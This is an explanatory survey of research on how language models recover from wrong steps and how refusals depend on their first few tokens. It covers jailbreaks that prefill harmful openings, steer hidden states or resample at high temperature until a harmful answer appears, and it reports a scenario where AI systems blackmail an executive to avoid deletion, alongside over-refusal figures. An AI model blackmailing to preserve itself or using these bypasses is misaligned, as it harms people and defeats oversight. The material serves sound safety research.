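If a model knows the right answer and goes wrong only because of an early token, replacing that token with the right fact should repair the rest of the text, and replacing it with another wrong fact should not. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output* with 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions, mostly about obscure facts. Three chat models answered them at temperature zero: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and the smaller ALLaM-2-7B. In 111 answers, the model stated a wrong fact and built at least one further claim on it. The researchers cut each of these answers off at the first wrong fact, inserted the right one and had the model continue.

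Inserting the right fact lowered the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, but inserting a different wrong fact worked just as well. Among the 97 answers that allowed a direct comparison, 45% had later errors after the right fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked each of the 111 questions on its own, the models answered only two correctly. The models never corrected their errors in the original answers.

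Some of the fall was bound to happen because Sadi and colleagues had picked these answers for containing later errors, so almost any new continuation would contain fewer. They could have measured how much of the fall comes from this selection by sampling new continuations after the original wrong fact, but they did not do this.

The result is still evidence against the idea that the truth was available and an early token blocked it, at least for obscure facts. It doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose models could often check the claims they had made. It also doesn't fully rule out the split answers that Yeom and colleagues describe, because a single answer at temperature zero cannot show whether the right one had a 20% probability. Another limit is that 72 of the 111 answers came from ALLaM-2-7B, the smallest of the three models.

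### Unlucky draws and missing knowledge

Repeated sampling can sometimes distinguish the two causes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Scattered answers like these suggest that the model is guessing.

| Repeated answers to one question | Likely cause | Most common answer |
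|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, with a few errors | Unlucky draws | Right |
| Sometimes right, but one error is more common | The model learned both and favours the wrong one | Wrong |
| Many different errors | Missing knowledge | Wrong, by a thin margin |
| The same error every time | A learned falsehood or a strongly favoured guess | Wrong |

Resampling is good at revealing errors that come from an unlucky draw, and it reveals missing knowledge when the model's guesses vary. It cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time, because the answers agree just as correct answers would. When the samples split between two answers, it also cannot show which one is right to someone who doesn't already know. In the Myanmar example, a majority vote would have chosen Yangon.

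A model that knows nothing about a yes/no question may still be right half the time, so an occasional right answer is weak evidence that it knows the answer. Rare right answers are also easy to miss in a small sample. When resampling doesn't reveal an error, a separate question about one claim may still reveal it, as it did with 13 and 9,677.

### Resampling sentences in long reasoning

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives them room to correct a mistake. This length also makes the effect of any one step harder to measure, because if a researcher removes a sentence, the model may write the same thing again a few lines later.

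Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Thought Branches* by resampling repeatedly. In their fictional scenario, an AI system with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to delete the system. For each of four open reasoning models, they collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from each sentence.

To find out whether a sentence's content comes back, they resample from that sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, they count the content as having returned and resample again from there. The content's "resilience" is the number of rounds it survives. To measure how much the content matters once it is gone, they compare the outcomes of continuations in which it never returned with those of the original text.

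Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models. Their content disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing it hardly changed the outcome. The KL divergence was 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points for an outcome that starts at 50%. Sentences that set out a plan, such as threatening the executive by email, had a larger effect.

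The models' stated wish to survive therefore probably did not cause the blackmail. Macar and colleagues caution that this is a null finding, and that a motive could influence a model without appearing in its text. The emails announcing the deletion also stayed in the prompt throughout, so the threat was still present after the experiment removed the models' remarks about it.

In another test, researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other models barely changed the rate of blackmail. When the model itself had produced a sentence with the same meaning at that point during resampling, the effect was much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. Inserting text may therefore not show what happens when a model writes the same idea on its own.

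Some wrong answers develop over several sentences rather than starting at one token. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions along with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They chose 40 questions on which the remark had led the model to that option, and for each question they selected a reasoning text that reached the wrong option without mentioning the professor. They then copied the opening sentences of that text into a prompt without the remark and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong option, and the increase was usually gradual.

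### Whether models recover from a wrong step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took written reasoning that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, cut the text off there and had the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-8B did worse on all three, with rates from 12% to 66%. Altering an early step caused more wrong answers than altering a late one. The figures for the hardest tasks are probably too high, because human annotators checked a random sample from those tasks and found a rate of 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels.

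A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model went wrong in only 3% to 17% of cases. But Jia and Mu altered the steps it wrote after its thinking text, when it may already have worked out the answer.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the models' thinking text. On school mathematics, three DeepSeek models openly corrected the error in less than 6% of cases. In another 55% to 78%, the thinking ended with a wrong result, yet the final answer was right. Qwen3-4B openly corrected itself more often, in 43% of the school problems and 82% of a harder set. Phan and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models detect errors without mentioning them. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, which makes it less likely that the models solved the problem afresh when writing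 the answer.

The models rarely recovered from their own wrong results. Without planted errors, they ended their thinking with a wrong result but then answered correctly on at most 1.9% of all problems. That is 0% to 11% of the cases in which the thinking ended wrong, depending on the model and the problem set. A planted error usually spoils a problem that the model could otherwise solve, whereas its own errors tend to fall on problems that are hard for it. These figures also exclude mistakes that the model fixed before it finished thinking.

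Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, partly controls for difficulty by using only mathematics problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 judged where each failed derivation first went wrong, and Theron had the model continue from that step eight times. The four models, none of them a reasoning model, had to state their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, their average stated confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%.

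Theron also changed the stated confidence to 10%, both with and without an instruction to recheck earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50%. The table shows how often each model still reached the right answer.

| Model | Continued unchanged | Confidence set to 10% | Set to 10%, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 27.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 20.8% | 32.5% |
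| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% |

These models seldom correct their errors on their own, even on problems they can solve. Three of the four can correct many more errors when the text signals doubt, so noticing the error is much of the difficulty. The Phi-4 figures are rough because they come from only 25 derivations.

Low stated confidence lowers accuracy when the step was right. When Llama continued from correct steps, it reached the right answer 82% of the time with a stated confidence of 95%, and 69% of the time with 10%. Suppose a separate monitor flags suspicious steps and inserts a stated confidence of 10%. Compared with 95%, this raises Llama's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the flagged step is wrong and lowers it by 13.0 when the step is right. The monitor therefore improves accuracy overall only if more than 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%,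 of its flags are correct.

A more direct remedy is to discard the wrong continuation. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, identifies the faulty one and resamples from the last correct thought. The method improved self-correction by 15% to 31% when it used an "oracle", an always-accurate check of whether the final answer is right. Someone who asks a model a factual question usually has no such check.

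## Why the first few tokens carry most of a refusal

Chat models begin most of their refusals in the same few ways. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues sent 330 harmful requests to two small chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a chat version of Google's Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, mostly changes the probabilities of these first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

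The first token alone separates most refusals from other replies. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 95% as the first token of its replies to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average of 26%. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B began the large majority of its refusals with "I", but almost none of its other answers, which most often began with "The" or "To".

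### How much training changes each position

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of safety training with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio between each token v's two probabilities, weighted by P. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and training raises the probability of one from 10% to 95%. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is then about 2.0. If training raises it only from 50% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.02.

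In this study, P came from the chat model and Q from its base model, which had no safety training. The researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 with disabled safeguards to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They then ran both models on these answers and compared the models' next-token distributions at each position. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later on.

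KL divergence measures every change in the distribution, including changes of style. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens that the base model favours more than the chat model does are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The remaining 0.5 may therefore have little to do with safety.

### Giving an untrained model a refusal opening

If the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, a base model should look safe once its reply begins with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by fixing the first words of the reply and letting the base model write the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, labelled the result harmful.

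| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% without any fixed opening, so an opening of roughly five words made the base models about as safe on this test as safety training had made the chat versions. Base models learn from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually keep refusing. Chat models show the same tendency in the other direction, giving harmful answers far more often when their replies already begin with compliance.

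Starting every reply with a refusal makes a model refuse more harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports that this method made Llama-3.1-8B respond safely to 99.0% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. But on a separate set of harmless requests, the share it refused rose from 10% to 29%. Safety training therefore has to teach the model when to open with a refusal, even if it teaches little about the rest of the reply.

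### Why training concentrates on the opening

Training can make a harmful answer rare by lowering only the probability of its first token. If that probability falls from 50% to 0.1%, the answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if the model would continue exactly as before after that token.

The usual training data does little to teach the model more than to open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers hardly ever begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises answers the model has written itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom writes a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

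*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. When a model trains on an example refusal, each token's score is raised in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model may give the first word of the refusal a probability of only 10%, so 1 − p is 0.9. If it gives a later word 95%, 1 − p is 0.05. The paper proves that the updates concentrate on the early tokens if the later probabilities are close to one.

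Their measurements only partly fit that condition. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of each next word in a refusal rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 50%. The push on a token with that probability is still 0.5. The proof therefore explains why training affects the opening more, but probably not the full size of the difference.

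### Does a single token decide?

Most refusals begin with "I", but so can a helpful reply such as "I can help". Changing the opening words often produces another refusal. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses under greedy decoding and sampled new replies at a temperature of 2. Of these replies, 43% differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens, but nearly half of those still began with a known refusal phrase.

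In a larger set of harmful requests, the share of replies with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2. The share of coherent replies that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the lost standard openings were replaced by less common refusals, such as a remark that the request is illegal.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested the role of the first token more directly. In the small chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B, one direction in the hidden states separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Kwon made the model comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests, then added this harm signal back at chosen positions in the reply.

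| Where Kwon restored the harm signal | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| First token only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole reply | 41% |

The "whole reply" here covers only the opening and the next 18 tokens, so the first half ends about seven tokens after the opening. In a follow-up, restoring the signal over the first third worked as well as restoring it throughout. This suggests that the refusal depends on a short run of early tokens and the first one alone is rarely enough.

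Part of the effect came from disturbing the model at all. In a related test, the harm signal restored 48% of refusals, while random signals of equal strength restored 14% on average. In a second experiment, Kwon instead added the full difference between the model's hidden states when refusing and when complying. Adding it over the first half of the reply restored 74% of refusals, compared with 78% over the whole reply and 13% at the first token alone. A random change of the same size restored none. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave similar results, but both models are small, and Kwon identified refusals by searching for set phrases.

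Kwon also examined whether compliance persists because something suppresses the model's safety training or because the model continues the text it has. When Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from drawing on its opening words, harmful content fell from 51% to 18% in the chat model and from 64% to 25% in the base model, which has no safety training to suppress. Most of the effect therefore probably comes from ordinary text continuation, as it does when a base model continues a refusal.

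### What happens before the first word

The model computes much of a refusal before it writes anything. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. More than 99% of the time, in all seven models they tested, the classifier gave a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) likewise places the decision at a control token just before the answer begins.

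The words of the refusal appear later in the computation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passes each token through 28 layers, called blocks. For 17 refusals that began "I'm sorry, but I", Howard and colleagues converted the hidden state after each block into token probabilities, as if that block were the last. At the position where the model wrote "sorry", that word was the top prediction in none of the 17 refusals after block 18, in 14 after block 22, and in all 17 after block 23. The word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", was the top prediction in 10 of the 17 after block 22. In nine of ten examples that the researchers plotted, it first became the top prediction between blocks 19 and 27. They note that this locates the wording of the refusal but not its cause.

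The tokens sampled after the prompt still matter even when the prompt accurately predicts whether the model will refuse. Apart from computing noise, the hidden state at the end of a prompt is the same every time someone sends that prompt. It can help explain why a model refuses one request and answers another, but not why it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request. The first few sampled tokens determine whether the model refuses or answers, with probabilities set by the hidden state.

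*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives further evidence that a refusal develops as the model writes. In one multilingual model, adding a harm signal at a middle layer made a refusal token more likely at that layer, but the gain disappeared within about two layers and never reached the output. Applying the same signal throughout the reply did produce refusals.

For reasoning models, the early window includes the start of the thinking text. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models with up to 20 billion parameters. A classifier given the hidden state at the first thinking token ranked a refused request above an answered one in 84% to 95% of pairs. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. When the researchers cut the thinking off after its first 20% and sampled eight final answers from each cut, the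 eight usually agreed on whether to refuse.

Some of this agreement is expected, because many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. But longer thinking didn't reliably improve results on the difficult cases either. Turning thinking on changed the most common outcome for at most 30% of requests in any set. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

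### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen Llama-2-7B-Chat's alignment by training it to recover after starting a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful request is followed by the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. The harmful beginning was up to 100 tokens long, and half of the time they left it out. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep the model useful.

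The training worked well against the failure it targeted. With five tokens of a harmful answer already in the reply, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Trying many temperatures and truncation settings produced a harmful answer for 54.9% of requests before the training and 11.3% after it. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to the prompt, fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's answers to ordinary requests became only slightly worse, with a judge preferring them to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

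The protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary chat version. One likely reason for the weakening is that the recovery examples contain much shorter harmful beginnings.

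Zhang and colleagues propose checking the reply while the model writes it. At regular intervals, the software inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, and a simple classifier reads the hidden state at that point. If the classifier detects harm, the software stops the reply. This method stopped nearly all harmful text at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, with few false alarms on ordinary test questions. The model's hidden states therefore contain clear evidence that the text is harmful even while the model continues writing it.

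*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which makes training harder by randomly removing a direction associated with refusal from the model's hidden states, so that the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it. The training also includes recoveries from harmful beginnings of 20 to 25 tokens. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, tests whether the gains extend to a different kind of attack, and MT-bench scores general conversation out of ten.

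| Additional training | ASR after a harmful beginning | ASR of CodeAttack | Harmless requests refused | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 87.1% | Not reported | 6.89 |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 58.8% | 39.5% | 6.27 |
| Refusals and recoveries | 3.0% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 6.28 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% | 28.5% | 5.94 |

More training on ordinary refusals hardly helped once an answer had begun badly, and it made the model refuse many harmless requests. Adding recoveries fixed the first problem and halved the refusals of harmless requests. DeepRefusal also blocked CodeAttack almost completely, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its conversation score. When the removal was applied at every opportunity, the model refused 49.5% of the harmless requests. On Mistral-7B, however, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time despite DeepRefusal.

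Other methods deepen the effect by changing what the training emphasises. Bach and colleagues penalise tokens that the base model still favours in harmful contexts, and report that this reduces attack success by 48% to 98%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models.

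Deciding early whether to refuse may be acceptable if the decision is harder to bypass than a stock phrase. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to begin by explicitly assessing the request and stating a decision, which the rest of the reply then follows. The trained and untrained models then diverge most at the tokens around that decision, instead of at the refusal phrase.

Ri and colleagues are more sceptical about safety methods for reasoning models. The training methods they tested made models refuse more harmless requests without making them reason much more about whether to refuse. Methods applied while the model writes either had little effect or caused the same increase in unnecessary refusals.

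### Protecting the opening during later training

Because so much of a refusal depends on a few tokens, later training can damage it by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the new data had nothing to do with safety. When they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities, and made the penalty much stronger at the first five tokens, the share rose to only 3.2% and the summaries were almost as good.

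The penalty reduced accuracy more on school mathematics, where the model scored 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it. The penalty was hardly necessary for Gemma, because training on the same conversations raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

### Checking for a refusal before sampling

A high temperature makes a model's writing more varied but also makes the model more likely to stray from the opening words of a refusal. Howard and colleagues' method, refusal-gated decoding, removes much of this risk without retraining. The software first decodes greedily and compares the text with a list of the model's known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, usually after two or three tokens, the software discards it and samples a reply at the high temperature. If the text keeps matching, the user receives the greedy refusal.

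In the invented example from the first section, 3% of replies opened with compliance. The gate would return the same greedy refusal every time, so none of those replies would reach the user. Howard and colleagues tested the method on seven models and 2,650 prompts. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the models' greedy refusals, and the gate raised this to 98.3%. The share of these prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples ranged from 14.5% to 38.2% across models without the gate, and from 1.5% to 11.9% with it. The next section covers how often refusals change at ordinary settings.

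The remaining failures come mostly from refusals the list does not cover. Qwen2.5-7B often refuses indirectly, and the gate missed 20% of its greedy refusals. The sampled replies still refused in about four fifths of those cases, so the model lost only 4.3% of its refusals overall.

The gate raised the typical response time by only 2.2% to 4.3% for prompts that the models answered. But it also preserves mistaken refusals, so the share of harmless prompts that received an answer fell by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The gate also doesn't help when the greedy reply itself complies with a harmful request, because it only restores refusals that the model would have given at temperature zero.

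### Models that do not write from left to right

In the models described so far, the first tokens a model draws are also the first words of its reply. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks, predicts words for all of them at once, and fills in some at each step. It can therefore fill in a word near the end of the reply before one at the beginning.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two open diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Both tended to predict "sorry" and "can't" within the first 8% of steps and the first 8% of positions. To separate the effect of position from that of timing, the researchers fixed a refusal sentence in the reply before the first step and varied its position. In the base version of LLaDA, a refusal at the beginning cut the rate of harmful answers from 86% to 8%, and one placed three quarters of the way through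 still cut it to 42%. In the base version of Dream, the later refusal only lowered the rate from 66% to 60%.

The effect of a refusal word also depends on the step at which it becomes final. Wang and colleagues made such a word final as soon as the model predicted it. In the base models, this reduced harmful answers if it happened in the first few steps, but had little effect after about the eighth.

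Unsafe replies often come close to being refusals. In LLaDA's chat version, signs of a refusal appeared during the writing of 98% of unsafe answers, but the model made a refusal word final in only 4% of them, compared with 98% of safe answers. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the decoding so that a refusal word becomes final once it has remained likely for several early steps. This lowered attack success rates for both models with little loss of usefulness.

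## How often refusals change when the same request is repeated

The simplest way to learn how firmly a model refuses a request is to send the same request many times. Differences between the answers then come from random sampling or computing noise, and differences between their labels can also come from the judge. In such tests, small chat models refuse most harmful requests every time when each request is sent only a few times. With more attempts, more of the requests produce at least one answer that a judge labels harmful.

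### Twenty answers per request

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard set, to four open chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, labelled each answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

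Larsen summarises the labels for each request in a Safety Stability Index, which is the share of answers that carry the most common label:

SSI = (number of answers with the most common label) / 20

If a request gets 12 refusals, five partial answers and three full ones, its index is 0.6. Larsen calls a request unstable when its index is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agree. A request "flips" if its answers have at least two different labels.

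The index measures consistency, not safety. A request has an index of 0.95 whether the model refuses it or answers it 19 times out of 20. A request with a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer therefore counts as stable.

| Model | Flips in 20 answers | Unstable requests | Flips in five answers at temperature 0 | Flips in five answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
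| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The columns for 20 answers and for five are not directly comparable, because the flip rate rises with the number of answers. A request with a 1% chance of an unusual label on each answer has about a 5% chance of flipping in five answers and an 18% chance in 20.

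With five answers per request, the average flip rate across the four models rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 13.9% at 0.3, 16.8% at 0.7 and 19.4% at 1. The share of fully compliant answers did not rise with temperature and was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that the text may have become less coherent at that setting.

If partial answers count as refusals, the average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 11.4%, so in more than half of the requests that flipped, the models only moved between refusing and answering partially.

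Requests for copyrighted text, such as a passage from a book, cause much of the instability. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 of this kind, with an average index of 0.568. Of these, 100 were unstable. An analysis of Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge found about 125 unstable requests among all 876, so copyright requests may well make up most of the total. Their exact share is uncertain because the unstable requests in the copyright, hacking and misinformation groups add up to more than 125. All 15 requests about self-harm were stable, with an average index of 0.990. Inconsistent refusals of requests for song lyrics are poor evidence that a model will sometimes explain how to build a weapon.

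Larsen also estimates how many attempts it takes to get full compliance. Of all combinations of request and model, 454 (13%) produced at least one fully compliant answer, and half of those would need two attempts or fewer on average. This makes compliance look easier to get than it usually is, because the estimate leaves out every combination that produced no fully compliant answer in 20 attempts. The estimate also includes the copyright requests. Estimating the number of attempts for the other 87% would take far more than 20 attempts per combination.

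### Ten thousand answers per request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. The requests came from StrongREJECT, which includes a trained judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.75 as harmful. The table compares the share of requests with a harmful greedy answer to the share with at least one harmful answer among the 10,000.

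| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With enough attempts, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to about 230 of the 313 requests, and Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so for about 56. Four of these models would look almost perfectly safe in a single greedy run.

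The last column is an ASR@10,000, not a harm probability. A request with a harm probability of only one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of counting as a success. The two columns differ in the decoding setting as well as in the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues developed an estimator, which a later section explains, that estimates each request's harm probability with fewer samples.

The number of attempts also changes which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but from about 1,000 samples per request the order was reversed. This can happen when one model has a higher chance of answering harmfully on a few requests and the other has a lower chance on many. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of answering harmfully on a tenth of the requests, model B has a 0.1% chance on four fifths of them, and both have no chance on the rest.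 On a single attempt at a random request, A is about six times as likely as B to give a harmful answer. After ten attempts per request, A has answered about 4% of the requests harmfully and B 0.8%. After 1,000 attempts, the figures are 10% for A and 51% for B.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method that engineers use to measure failure rates in electronic parts by making them fail sooner. Broadwater stresses the models mainly by repeating prompts and varying the temperature. The study used about 90 prompts in 18 risk categories to test OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3N E4B. With three answers per prompt at temperature zero, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50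 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In this longer test, every model failed at least once on more prompts than it had in the shorter one.

The measured gap between two models depends heavily on what counts as a failure. At temperature zero, 5.4% of Gemma's answers and 1.3% of GPT-OSS's were harmful, a ratio of about four to one. When Broadwater also counted answers that merely failed to refuse, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%, or about 11 to one. Counting gibberish as well left Gemma at 19.5% but raised GPT-OSS to 7.8%, reducing the ratio to 2.5 to one.

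Temperature made little difference to the overall failure rates of three of the models. The rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8. Harmful and non-refusing answers accounted for less than two points of the original 8%, so most of the improvement must have come from fewer gibberish answers. The stable averages are compatible with Larsen's rising flip rates. A model that always fails on five of 90 prompts and a model that fails on every prompt one time in 18 both have a failure rate of 5.6%, but only the second changes its behaviour between attempts.

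In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) drew up to five answers per prompt from several models and found that about three revealed most of the harmful behaviour they could observe. They argue that a few samples are usually enough, but the evidence is weak because the models were very small (one had half a billion parameters) and the study used simple text rules to judge the answers.

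The levelling off also shows only that the frequent failures had already appeared. For a request with a harm probability of 50%, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 50% with one sample, 87.5% with three and 97% with five, so the curve flattens quickly. For a request with a harm probability of 0.1%, the chances are 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. That curve is still rising steadily at five samples, but it is far too low to notice. Most of the requests that Angell and colleagues added to their count after the first few samples probably have a low harm probability, like the second example.

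### False alarms from the judge

All these counts depend on the judge, and checking more answers per prompt gives it more chances to make a mistake (see the first section). Suppose a judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless answers, which would look excellent in an ordinary accuracy test. If its errors are independent and it checks 1,000 answers per prompt, it will wrongly flag at least one answer on about 63% of prompts, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

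Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can matter. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used, then judged the answers with several methods.

| Method of judging | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Search for known refusal phrases | 100% |
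| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual review | About 42% |

The phrase search counts every answer that lacks a refusal phrase as a success, including incoherent text that only repeats words from the request. The Qwen3 judge is a much stricter test because it also checks whether an answer is specific and convincing. The manual review relied on one author's subjective judgement.

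A stricter judge halves the headline figure but does not bring it near zero. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 requests to this model once each, none of the three automatic methods counted any success. After 100 attempts, the manual review found harmful answers to about 21 of the requests, and it largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge.

Other judges have error rates far above the 0.1% in the example. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a combination of judges that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe answers and misses 16.4% of hazardous ones. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of ten safe answers to a prompt 99% of the time. Its developers tuned it to miss as few hazardous answers as possible, and they use its rates to compare systems with a fixed reference, not as exact measurements. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*,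 report that their yes-or-no judge flagged 61% to 70% of models' answers to plain, harmless prompts as successful attacks. They decided not to report attack success rates.

False alarms are especially likely when the text is strange. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a judge that flagged replies containing only an end-of-text marker or a placeholder for an unknown token. High temperatures produce more broken text, so some of the extra successes counted at those settings may be false alarms.

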